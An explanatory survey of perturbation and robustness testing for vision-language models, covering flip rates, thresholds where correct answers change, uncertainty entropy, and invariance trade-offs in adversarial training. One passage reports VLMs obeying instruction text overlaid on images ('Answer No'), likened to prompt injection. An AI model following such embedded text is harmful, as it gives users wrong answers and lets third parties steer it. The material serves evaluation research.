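# Input perturbation as a robustness test for vision-language models: changes too small to matter and changes that alter the question

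## How a perturbation test works and why the size of the change matters

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Examples include Google's Gemini models and Alibaba's open Qwen-VL models. A VLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *UMPIRE* (Lau, Dao and colleagues, 2026) represents the model as a probability distribution over possible answers given the whole input, both image and text. Software can sample from that distribution at random, so the same question may get "two" on one run and "three" on the next. It can also pick the most likely token every time, which makes the answer repeatable.

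Benchmarks for vision-language models usually report the share of questions that a model answers correctly on one fixed set of pictures. This score does not show whether the model would have given the same answer if the photographer had stood a step to the left. A perturbation is a deliberate change to the image, video or question. In a perturbation test, the evaluator asks the model a question with a known answer, makes such a change, asks again and compares the two answers.

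Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, ran the test at scale, with 27 altered versions of each image and ten rewordings of each question written by a language model. They switched off random sampling for most of their runs. They chose questions with short, closed answers (yes or no, a letter, a single word) so that a program could compare answers by matching text. Longer answers need a judge to decide whether they mean the same thing. Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, use a language model for this and treat two answers as the same if each implies the other.

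The main kinds of change are these:

- Noise, blur and compression degrade the pixels and leave everything in its place; *RECAP* (2026), for instance, re-encodes images as JPEG files at qualities from 70, where the damage is nearly invisible, down to 10, where blocks stand out.
- Geometric changes shift the image by a few pixels, pad it, crop it, rescale it or rotate it.
- Rewording puts the same question in other words or another language.
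- Generated edits alter what the picture shows, as when an ostrich gains a third leg and "How many legs does this animal have?" gets a new answer.
- Frame changes apply to video, and they either alter the look of every frame, as *VideoHEDGE* (2026) does with brightness, contrast and colour, or alter which frames the model sees, in what order and at what speed.

An evaluator can adjust the strength of most perturbations, for example by changing the blur radius or the number of pixels in a shift. Benchmarks tend to call this strength "severity". *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) runs 42 corruptions at three severities each, plus seven transforms that are either on or off, for 133 settings in all.

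The most important property of a perturbation is its effect on the correct answer. A meaning-preserving change keeps the same correct answer to the particular question being asked, while a meaning-changing one makes the answer different or impossible to determine.

### The window between two thresholds

Let *s* be the strength of a perturbation, and suppose that the model answers the original question correctly. Let *m* be the smallest strength at which the model's answer changes, and *c* the smallest strength at which the correct answer changes or becomes impossible to determine. A changed answer can expose an error only where

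*m* ≤ *s* < *c*.

The model repeats its original answer at strengths below *m*, so the test detects no error. At *c* and above, the original answer is no longer correct, so a changed answer is not in itself evidence of an error. An unchanged answer suggests an error at those strengths, and some tests deliberately change the correct answer to make use of this. If *c* is lower than *m*, no strength of that perturbation can expose an error through a changed answer.

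Suppose an evaluator blurs a photograph of a street with a red bus close to the camera and a second bus far down the road, only a dozen pixels wide. The evaluator asks a model two questions, "How many buses?" and "What colour is the nearest bus?" The distant bus disappears into the background at a blur radius of 4 pixels, while the near bus stays visibly red up to a radius of 60. Neither of the model's answers changes until the radius reaches 10.

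For the colour question, the window runs from radius 10 to 60, and a model that switches from "red" to "blue" inside it has made a mistake. The counting question has no window. When the model switches from "two" to "one" at radius 10, it gives the answer a person would give for the same blurred image. Between radius 4 and 10 it still answers "two", although the image no longer supports that answer, and a simple comparison with the original answer counts this as a pass.

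So *c* depends on both the image and the question, and it cannot be determined from the blur filter's settings. Zhang and colleagues defend blur as a change that keeps the full content of an image, "without introducing new objects or removing existing ones". That holds when the question is about the colour of the near bus, but when the question is how many buses there are, it holds only until the far bus disappears. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out the same difficulty with rotation, which could affect the answer to "Is the ball on the left blue?" but should not affect the answer to "Is there an elephant in the room?"

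One way to locate *c* is to test people. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) did this for image classifiers, simpler systems that only label a picture. About 2,000 participants saw images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they showed a car. The researchers scored each distorted image on a scale of visual change from 0 to 1, because the same filter setting can have opposite effects on different pictures (brightening reveals objects in a dark photograph but washes them out in a bright one). They then looked for the point where human accuracy fell significantly. On ImageNet photographs, it was 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.84 for artificial frost and 0.48 for colour jitter. On the much smaller images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the limit for frost was 0.61. All these limits apply to telling cars from other things, so a different task, such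 as counting distant cars, would need its own experiment.

Finding *m* is easier, since the evaluator can vary the strength of the change and observe the effect. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) describes a procedure in which a program applies blur, noise, compression and downsampling together at rising levels and keeps the first image in which the model no longer recognises something it had recognised before. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead chose the levels for *VLM-UQBench* by hand with a visualisation tool, to avoid changes "too weak (no effect)" or "too strong (catastrophic failure)".

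Evidence also contradicts the window picture's assumption that effects grow steadily with strength, so that an answer, once changed, stays changed. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred the images of twelve benchmarks in seven steps, the last so heavy that object outlines vanish. At that last step, 49.2% of the answers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, matched its answers to the clean images, but only 32.2% had matched at every step. The remaining 17% had changed and then changed back, and a test at the heaviest blur alone would have recorded them as unaffected.

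Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern across 19 types of corruption in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*. They distinguish between answers that go wrong at some severity and then recover, and answers that stay wrong. The correct answer itself can also change and then change back. Turning a photograph upside down changes the answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?", and turning it all the way round restores the original answer. The two thresholds can still be defined as the strengths at which each change first occurs, but a test at a single strength inside the window can miss an error that a neighbouring strength would expose. Evaluators therefore need to test several strengths and report a result for each.

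### Testing robustness and estimating uncertainty

Researchers perturb inputs for two purposes, and a change that moves no answers has a different value for each.

A robustness test checks whether a model keeps its answer when the input changes but its meaning does not. If the answer stays the same, the model passes, which shows that it withstood that change at that strength. The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of perturbed inputs on which the model's answer differs from its answer to the original. It needs no answer key, provided that the changes really preserve meaning. The share of images on which at least one perturbation changes the answer is much higher, because each image is tested with many perturbations. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one benchmark of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, Rosenfeld and colleagues report a flip rate of 7%, but at least one perturbation changed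 the answer on 36% of images.

Flip rate and accuracy measure different things, and Hu and colleagues write separate requirements for keeping a prediction and for keeping it correct. Over all the pairs of clean and corrupted images that Sui and colleagues tested, 12.0% of answers went from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by only about 7 points, although nearly 17% of answers had switched between right and wrong. These shares are higher than an ordinary benchmark would give, because Sui and colleagues had picked questions that react to corruption. A larger model does not always have a lower flip rate. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters flipped as often as one with 2 billion, or more often, under several perturbations.

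When a model samples answers at random, its answers can vary even if the input stays the same. This sampling noise causes some flips, so a flip rate of 6% means little if unchanged inputs produce 5%. In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues compare how often an uncertainty score rises after a perturbation with how often it rises between two halves of the answers sampled for the same clean input.

A model can also pass the test without being robust. On some questions, no model changes its answer under any corruption, perhaps because the wording gives the answer away, so these questions can't be used to distinguish robust models from fragile ones. Sui and colleagues discarded such questions, along with near-duplicates, and kept 849 of 4,000. Low sensitivity can also provably reduce accuracy when a small change in pixels alters the correct answer.

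Uncertainty estimation starts from one question whose answer nobody has checked. A program perturbs the input several times, collects the model's answers and takes disagreement among them as a warning that the original answer may be wrong. The usual score is answer entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of the answers that give a particular reply and the sum runs over the different replies. Ten identical answers give zero. Ten answers split five, three and two give about 1.03 with natural logarithms.

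Researchers judge such a score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A score with a high AUROC makes selective prediction possible, in which the model answers only when its uncertainty is low enough and otherwise passes the question to a person.

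If a perturbation is too mild to change any answer, the model passes the robustness test on every question. For uncertainty estimation, however, every question then has an entropy of zero, so entropy can't separate right answers from wrong ones and the AUROC is 0.5. The change has to be strong enough to make the wrong answers vary. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows a picture of a bag that a model calls a "pouch". Repeated sampling on the unchanged image gives "pouch" every time, so the wrong answer has an entropy of zero. Sampling on slightly altered copies gives "pouch", "bag" and "pocket".

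Too strong a change can make the uncertainty estimate too high. If the perturbation alters the meaning of the input, Zhang and colleagues argue, a model may reasonably give varied answers because the questions are now different. The entropy then rises even though the model was not uncertain about the original. *Uncertainty-o* (2025) supports this for video, where cropping the picture overstated uncertainty and changing the playback speed gave better estimates. For uncertainty estimation, the perturbation should therefore change wrong answers more than right ones, and researchers tune the strength of blur and rewording to achieve this.

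### How invalid items distort the flip rate

Suppose that a benchmark builder blurs 1,000 images and assumes that every correct answer stays the same. That assumption is wrong for 50 of them, such as the street with the distant bus. The model changes its answer on 80% of those 50 items, which gives 40 flips, and on 4% of the 950 valid items, which gives another 38. The measured flip rate is 7.8%, almost double the true rate of 4%. About half of the measured flips occur on items where the blur made the original answer invalid, so they shouldn't count as instability.

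In general, the measured rate is *e*·*a* + (1 − *e*)·*f*, where *e* is the share of invalid items, *a* the flip rate on those items and *f* the flip rate on valid ones. The distortion grows as models improve. If *f* alone drops to 1%, the measured rate is 4.95%, and four fifths of that comes from the invalid items. Rankings can also reverse. A second model that flips on 5% of valid items but only 20% of invalid ones scores 5.75%. It looks more stable than the model at 7.8%, even though it flips more often on valid items and is less likely to change its answer when the right answer has changed.

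Such items get into benchmarks. *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations* (2022) tested models that find a video from its caption. One of its text changes turned "a girl who does gymnastics" into "a girl who does not gymnastics", and another swapped the genders. The paper acknowledges that these captions no longer describe the video. With one exception, retrieval scores fell little under negation, so a robustness score that included the negated captions would have rewarded models for overlooking the word "not".

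The remedy is to check each item before counting it. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which tests only text, accepts a reworded problem only if it keeps the original numbers and reference answer, and uses a language model to confirm that the meaning is unchanged. Image tests often rely on a general argument instead of checking each item. Rosenfeld and colleagues write that for "the vast majority of images" their cropping removes nothing the question needs, so a few items in every hundred could still be invalid. Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed 7% of its answers under padding and cropping, but it also changed 6% under sideways shifts that wrap the image around and lose no pixels, so lost content probably explains little of the 7%.

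## Small pixel changes that alter the correct answer

A tiny pixel change can alter the correct answer to a question about an image, and a model that has learned to ignore tiny changes will then be wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows this for image classifiers. Its experiments use MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, where the only question is which digit the image shows.

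The work belongs to research on adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. Typically an attacker looks for an unnoticeable change that makes the classifier switch labels. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates such images during training and teaches the classifier to keep their original labels. Some classifiers also come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no change below a given size can alter their label for a given image. Both defences assume that every change below a given size preserves the image's meaning.

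### Two opposite failures

Tramèr and colleagues compare a classifier *f* with an oracle *O*, an idealised person who gives every image its true label or says that it shows no digit. They consider an image *x* that *f* labels correctly and an altered image *x′* at most *ε* away.

- In a sensitivity failure, *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*), although a person would still give the old label.
- In an invariance failure, *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*), although *O*(*x′*) is now a different digit.

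Counting how often a model's answer flips reveals only sensitivity failures. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that assigns one label to everything. Its answer never flips, so it misses every change of digit. A more realistic example is a classifier that rounds each pixel to black or white before reading the digit. The rounding erases most small changes, but it can also erase the difference between an image people read as a one and an image they read as a four.

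The definition of an invariance failure leaves out pictures that no longer show any digit. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied the equivalent case by heavily altering CIFAR-10 photographs while holding the classifier's label fixed. The classifier remained almost fully confident in that label even where the object had turned into coloured noise. A second classifier, used in place of human viewers, recognised only 48.5% of the most heavily altered images, and a pilot with five people also found a gap.

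### Why pixel distance cannot stand in for meaning

Researchers measure the size of a change by the number of pixels that differ (the ℓ0 norm), the largest change to any single pixel (ℓ∞), or the square root of the summed squared changes (ℓ2). None of these measures indicates whether an image's meaning has changed. Tramèr and colleagues turn a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. Moving a 20-pixel-tall digit one pixel sideways changes at least 40 pixels, at least two in each row, but leaves the digit the same. They also replace a goldfinch with a pineapple in a photograph at an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size is invisible.

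They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image with the same label as *x* is closer to *x* than any image with a different label. Where a distance is misaligned, the tradeoff follows in four steps:

1. Let *ε\**(*x*) be the size of the smallest change that turns *x* into an image of another class, and call that image *x*₂.
2. Because the distance is misaligned at *x*, some image *x*₁ has the same label as *x* but lies further away than *x*₂.
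3. Suppose the developer trains the classifier to keep its label within a radius smaller than *ε\**(*x*). Then *x*₁ lies outside the protected region, and the classifier may get it wrong, which is a sensitivity failure.
4. Suppose the radius is larger than *ε\**(*x*). Then *x*₂ lies inside the region, and a classifier that meets its training goal gives *x*₂ the label of *x*. That is an invariance failure.

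The failure in step 4 is certain, unlike the one in step 3, which is only possible. A classifier that agreed with the oracle everywhere would label both images correctly, but it would count as not robust at the larger radius because it changes its answer on *x*₂. The argument therefore counts against the training goal and any test that scores models by it, but it doesn't prove that no model can get both images right.

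A better distance would remove the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned one is as hard as solving the classification task. With an aligned distance, a classifier could store one example of each class and give any new image the label of the nearest example. It would be perfect because alignment guarantees that the nearest example has the right label. Conversely, a perfect classifier defines an aligned distance that is 0 between images with the same label and 1 otherwise.

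Theory also gives a reason to expect *ε\**(*x*) to be small. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove that for any way of sorting all *n*-by-*n* images into classes, an ℓ2 change that grows only as √*n* can move almost all images in every class but one into another class. This would apply to sorting by a person too. By comparison, the typical distance between two random images grows as *n*. But these images include every possible grid of pixels, and most look like static, so the result may not hold for ordinary photographs.

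### The digit experiment

To test real classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues needed digits that people would label differently after a small edit. Their program took a test digit, such as an 8, and searched the training set for the nearest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts, shears and changes in size. It then edited the 8 to look more like that image.

One version of the program limited the number of changed pixels. It grouped the differing pixels into clusters and looked for a subset that was enough to change the digit. Successful edits changed 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average. Another version could change every pixel, but by no more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

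Forty people labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An edit succeeded if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. The program succeeded on 55% of images when it limited the number of pixels changed. When it instead limited how much each pixel could change, it succeeded on 21% at a limit of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. Hand edits at 0.4 succeeded 88% of the time. Edits within the 0.4 limit can therefore change the correct label of most digits, although researchers were already reporting robust accuracy at that limit.

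The next table shows the share of successful program-made edits for which each classifier's answer matched the new human label. ABS and Binary-ABS compare the image with a learned model of how each digit looks, and Binary-ABS first rounds the pixels to black or white. The sparse classifier is designed to undo changes to a few pixels. An asterisk marks edits outside the kind or size of change the defence covers.

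| Classifier | Few pixels changed | Up to 0.3 per pixel | Up to 0.4 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| Adversarial training (ℓ∞, 0.3) | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| Adversarial training (ℓ2, 2) | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

Every defended classifier did worse than the undefended one in every column. The two right-hand columns are based on only a few dozen images each, so small differences between defences mean little, and the undefended classifier was not very reliable there either. The researchers found stronger evidence by training a series of classifiers with the same design against ℓ∞ limits from 0 to 0.4. Classifiers trained against higher limits agreed with people less often, and even those trained against limits below 0.1 did worse than the one trained without a defence.

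They also tested a classifier certified to be at least 87% accurate on the test set under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On all 100 program-made edits of that size, including those that failed to change the label people gave, it gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made edits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing among ten digits. The proof is valid, but it guarantees agreement with the original label, which people no longer give to many of these images.

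Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because MNIST contains neat, centred digits and few that lie between two classes. Tramèr and colleagues use a toy model to show how a classifier can exploit this. Each input has two numbers. The first is +½ or −½, and its sign is the true class. The second is +1 or −1, and in tidy training data its sign matches the true class about 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only the second number scores about 95%, and no change smaller than 1 can change its answer. But a change of just over ½ to the first number can flip the true class without changing the classifier's answer.

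Training on randomly rotated and shifted digits makes such shortcuts harder to use. It brought the robust classifiers' answers closer to the human labels, but the classifiers trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended classifier.

### Later work on digits and photographs

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, repeated the comparison on 100 of the hand-made digits. A standard classifier scored 80.0% and an adversarially trained one 57.9%. When they added 500 label-changing images, labeled by ten people, to the adversarial training, the score rose to 71.0%, recovering more than half of the loss. But accuracy on ordinary attacks fell to 79.0%, from 88.9% with adversarial training alone. The human labels mattered, because retraining the standard classifier with the algorithm's own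 labels cut its accuracy on normal digits from 99.9% to 7.9%.

Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because no other image dataset had strongly robust classifiers at the time. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed that small changes can also alter what people see in animal photographs. They used neural networks to find pixel changes with an ℓ2 size of at most 30, a range in which random changes leave people's judgements stable. Changes found with ordinary networks barely affected people. With changes found using adversarially trained networks, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers designed changes to make people see one particular animal out of nine, people chose it 60% of the time, against a chance rate of 11%.

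Pixel changes that alter the correct answer can distort benchmark scores, because benchmarks often generate their test images by attacking the classifier under test. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, treat a change of 8/255 per pixel as too small to alter the label of a CIFAR-10 photograph, but expect that changes of 16/255 or more may alter it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that some labels no longer fit at 8/255. Three members of their team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attack images (out of 10,000) that had fooled their best classifier. They judged 727 invalid, either because the object was no longer clear or because the picture now seemed to show something else. Excluding the invalid images raised the classifier's score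 from 73.7% to 79.5%. The judges were few and not independent, but a benchmark that counts such images penalises some answers that people would also give.

Addepalli and colleagues also tried to address the problem through training. At 16/255, ordinary adversarial training teaches a classifier to answer "frog" even when the altered picture looks partly like a deer. One standard method lost 16 points of accuracy on clean photographs when they raised its limit from 8/255 to 16/255. Their alternative trains the classifier one way on changes that probably keep the label and another way on changes that may alter it. It was more robust than earlier methods at both limits, but it relies on automatic substitutes for human judgement.

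It is easier to study whether the tradeoff is avoidable when a program can compute the correct answer. In *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, Dong and Qin (2026) used neural networks that find the set of links with the lowest total weight connecting all the points of a graph. They trained a network to ignore extra pieces attached in a way that provably cannot affect the original answer. The network then wrongly changed its answer in 0.52% to 2.02% of cases, depending on the method, down from 2.91%. But when an attached piece did change the correct answer, the network responded in only 66.0% to 79.0% of cases, down from 97.6%.

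Its response to a different edit, lowering the cost of an existing link, stayed near 99.5%, so testing only that edit would have missed the loss. Running the conventionally trained network separately on each self-contained block of the graph removed all the observed errors and preserved both responses, so the task itself didn't force the loss.

### From a fixed label to a question about an image

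For a VLM, the oracle must take both the image *x* and the question *q* as input. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) uses such an oracle to define label-preserving changes. The smallest edit that changes the correct answer then has a size *ε\**(*x*, *q*), and the four-step argument applies to each question separately.

No single distance between images, however good, can be aligned with every question. In version A of the street photograph with the two buses, the distant bus is missing, and in version B the near bus is blue instead of red. An aligned distance must place A closer to the original than B for the question "What colour is the nearest bus?", but must place B closer for "How many buses?".

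The same difficulty affects attempts to make a VLM's image encoder robust. The encoder turns the picture into numbers for the language model. Many encoders do this without access to the question, so adversarial training has to set a single limit on pixel changes that applies to every question a user might ask. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, supplies the encoder for several VLMs. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, report that adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP significantly lowers its accuracy on clean images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that robust versions of CLIP did worse than the original in most tests of natural variation, which included visual question answering. Excessive invariance would explain both results, but so would overfitting to the fine-tuning data, which Xing and colleagues also observed.

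VLMs show invariance failures even without such training. Zhou and colleagues found that when an edit changed the correct count in a picture, Qwen2.5-VL-3B kept its old answer in 131 of the 138 cases it had initially answered correctly. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of the image that the question was about. Across six VLMs and three benchmarks, next-token probabilities barely changed on 40% to 97% of samples.

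The encoders' outputs often contained information about the blur. On 83 such samples, a simple classifier reading each encoder's output could tell blurred images from clean ones 72% to 79% of the time, yet the VLM's most likely token changed on only 2% to 11%. In these cases the language model made little use of this information. The cause therefore differs from the one in the digit experiment, where training had made the classifiers insensitive to pixel changes.

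A VLM test can also use the question as its control, by pairing the same image edit with questions whose answers should change and questions whose answers should not. Rosenfeld and colleagues did this by rotating images in 30-degree steps. Answers changed much more often for questions about direction or position in the frame, as they should, but a considerable number also changed for questions that rotation should not affect.

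## Image shifts of a few pixels that change a model's answer

Moving an image two pixels to the left can change a VLM's answer. When Rosenfeld and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?", it answered "yes" for the original image and "no" after a two-pixel shift. Other small shifts often changed the answer too. The probability of "yes" changed by large amounts rather than staying near one half, so a near-tie between the two answers does not explain the changes.

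They used four public benchmarks. NaturalBench (7,600 items) pairs each question with two photographs that have different correct answers, so a model can't score well without looking at the picture. TextVQA (5,000 items) asks about text in photographs, DocVQA (5,000) about documents, and SeedBench (about 14,000) about objects, counts, positions and scenes. Each image has 27 variants:

- Eight shift the image sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, and the strip that leaves one edge reappears at the other.
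- Eight add a border of 4 to 16 pixels or crop the same amount.
- Three shrink the image to 90%, and two of these fill the lost space with black or white.
- Two rotate it by 30 degrees, one in each direction, on an enlarged canvas that keeps the corners.
- Six print a short red text near the centre, such as "NO" or "Answer 'Yes'".

An image counts as stable for a model if the model gives the same answer for the original and every variant, which means an answer entropy of zero. Otherwise, it counts as unstable.

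### Flips per input and flips per image

On NaturalBench, five small open models changed their answers on 4% to 9% of the perturbed inputs. The share of images with at least one changed answer was about a third for three of the models, 23% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 52% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

The next table gives the results by type of change. The first figure in each cell is the share of perturbed inputs that changed the model's answer, and the second is the share of images with at least one changed answer. The results for the two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, cover only the first 560 images.

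| Change (variants per image) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift (8) | 6% / 17% | 8% / 19% | 7% / 17% |
| Padding or cropping (8) | 7% / 17% | 8% / 18% | 7% / 17% |
| Rescaling (1) | 8% / 8% | 8% / 8% | 6% / 6% |
| Rescaling with padding (2) | 8% / 9% | 8% / 11% | 8% / 10% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees (2) | 8% / 17% | 8% / 15% | 8% / 16% |
| Overlaid text (6) | 9% / 25% | 34% / 92% | 12% / 41% |
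| All (27) | 7% / 36% | 14% / 93% | 8% / 49% |

Without the overlaid text, the commercial models' results are similar to the small open model's. GPT-4o's 93% comes almost entirely from the text, which also causes more than half of its individual flips. The six texts contradict one another, so a model that always followed one of them, such as the instruction to answer "I don't know", would flip on only 17% of the text inputs but on nearly every image.

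The gap between 7% and 36% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows how unevenly flips are distributed. If each of the 27 variants had an independent 7% chance of flipping, the share of images with at least one flip would be

1 − 0.93²⁷ ≈ 86%.

Only 36% of the images have any flips, less than half the share expected if flips were independent. An average flip rate of 7% over 27 variants is 1.9 flips per image. Because all the flips fall on that 36%, an unstable image flips on about 5 of its 27 variants. The other models show the same clustering. Independent flips would affect 67% of images for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 92% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

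Flips would cluster somewhat even if all images were equally fragile, because shifts of 12 and 16 pixels produce nearly the same picture. All 27 comparisons also use the answer to the original image as their reference. If that answer is the unusual one, most of the variants count as flips even though the model is consistent on everything except the original.

The per-input rate estimates how often a single random change from this set alters an answer, while the per-image rate is the share of images for which at least one change in the set does so. Adding variants can raise the per-image rate but never lower it, so the rate is comparable only between tests that use the same variants.

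### Why a few pixels can matter

The image encoders of most VLMs cut a picture into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turn each patch into a token. A small shift moves the picture relative to this fixed grid, so a letter that was inside one patch may now straddle two. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats the grid's position as a source of error. It averages predictions over several grid positions without changing the model, which requires one run per position.

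The grid is unlikely to be the only cause. Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, placed benchmark images in the top-left corner or the centre of a larger white canvas. For models that don't resize their input, the corner position keeps the original patch boundaries. Accuracy was still consistently lower there than in the centre, so the models also depend on where the content lies in the frame. Padding in one direction lowered accuracy by 5% to 18%, while padding in both directions lowered it by at most 10%, despite adding more tokens. Schild and de Melo attribute this to stretched image shapes that the models' position codes handle badly. Their canvases were up to six times the original size, so the results suggest possible causes of flips under a 16-pixel shift but don't measure how much each contributes.

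Resizing before the encoder also matters. LLaVA-1.5-7B reduces every image to 336 by 336 pixels, so a 4-pixel shift in a picture 1,024 pixels wide shrinks to little more than one pixel. This may partly explain why its answers flip least. Shrinking the picture to 90% changed 2% of its answers, compared with 8% and 9% for the two Qwen models, which adapt the number of tokens to the size of the image.

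### Whether the changes really preserve the answer

Rosenfeld and colleagues describe their changes as "benign", but rotation can alter the correct answer to a question about direction or position. A 30-degree rotation leaves a left-facing sculpture facing mostly left, but it moves an object in the top right corner to near the top centre or the right-hand edge.

To separate such questions, they asked another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to pick out the NaturalBench questions about position in the frame, the direction something faces or moves, and order along an axis, such as "third from the right". They treated questions about an object's properties, or about relations within the scene ("Is the cup on the table?"), as independent of rotation. Some of the flips that rotation caused on these questions could come from sorting mistakes, since a changed answer to a directional question in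 the wrong group would look like instability.

This problem has little effect on the headline rate. Only two of the 27 variants are rotations, and removing them leaves Qwen2.5-VL-7B's flip rate at about 7%.

Sideways shifts can also change an answer because an object at the left edge may reappear at the right edge or be split between the two. Counting questions would be especially vulnerable to this, but they are probably more fragile than questions about the overall scene for another reason, such as their reliance on small details. On SeedBench, a shift changed at least one answer on 31% of counting questions and 14% of scene questions. Shrinking the picture, which moves nothing across the edge, did so on 16% and 7%, almost the same ratio.

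Overlaid text differs from the other changes because it can carry an instruction, such as "Answer 'No'". Rosenfeld and colleagues call it the least benign of their changes and compare its effect with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model processes. When the correct answer was "yes", accuracy fell from 73% to 52% with "Answer 'No'" and rose to 81% with "Answer 'Yes'". On questions whose correct answer was the letter A or B, none of these texts changed accuracy by more than about a percentage point. If the red text did harm mainly by cluttering the picture, accuracy should have fallen on those questions too.

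*Same Answer, Different Representations* tests three versions of the same box on each picture and records how often the answer of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, changes. An empty box changes 4.3% of answers, a box of random characters 6.4%, and a box that names an answer the model had not chosen 19.2%, so most of the effect comes from what the text means.

Adding text to an image does not change the correct answer to a question about the scene, so a model that obeys the text has made an error. The model has failed to separate the user's instructions from the content of the image, and pooling this error with those caused by pixel shifts obscures both problems. If the question is about writing in the picture, the new text may change the correct answer. On SeedBench, overlaid text changed at least one answer on 58% of text-understanding questions but on only 12% to 18% of questions in the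 other categories.

In a supplementary test in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, mild blur and compression flipped 7% to 8% of answers on 100 images, about as many as the geometric changes did. Blur and compression cannot move an object, so altered positions are unlikely to explain most of the instability, although the sample is small and comes from a different dataset.

### Stable answers are more often correct

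Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of the NaturalBench questions correctly. Its accuracy was 88% on visually stable images, which made up 71% of the total in this analysis. These figures imply about 56% accuracy on the unstable images, close to chance for questions with two possible answers.

A stable answer can still be wrong. The model gave stable but wrong answers on about 8.5% of all images. These made up 40% of its errors, and a shift test would not detect them.

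The model's confidence explains much of the link between visual stability and correctness. Stability and confidence had a correlation of 0.76, so a user who can see the model's probabilities already has much of the same information. Stability is more useful when a commercial model hides its probabilities or reports poor ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would be right, using only the stability of small open models on the same question. It identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, and 92% of the answers it selected were correct, compared with 82% of Gemini's answers overall. Gemini's own confidence identified 21% of the correct answers at the same 92% precision.

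This works because different models tend to be unstable on the same images, but the overlap is modest. Pairs of open models scored between 0.11 and 0.35 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

Small shifts also correct almost as many answers as they make wrong. Across nearly 28,000 shifted inputs from SeedBench, 694 of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers changed from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right.

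### Movement inside the model when the answer stays the same

An unchanged answer can hide a change in the model's internal state. *Same Answer, Different Representations* measures this with representations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes for each token. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original image and on an altered copy.
2. Take a representation from the final layer of the language model in each run, either just before the answer begins or averaged over the answer itself.
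3. Compute the cosine distance between the two, which is 0 when they point in the same direction.
4. Compare it with the typical distance between two unrelated images.

The main experiment uses Qwen3-VL-2B and repeats the test on four sets of 3,500 SeedBench images. The program scores the probability of each answer option instead of sampling an answer, so sampling noise doesn't affect the flip rates. Shifts, padding, cropping and rescaling each flip 6% to 8% of answers, rotation flips 12.2%, and instructive text flips 19.2%. At least one change flips the answer on 37.6% of images, close to the third that Rosenfeld and colleagues found.

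Sideways shifts moved the representation by 4% of the distance between unrelated images, and rotation moved it by 9%. Instructive text moved it by 78% on average. The paper concludes that a model's answer can stay the same while its representation of the image moves into a region that normally belongs to other images.

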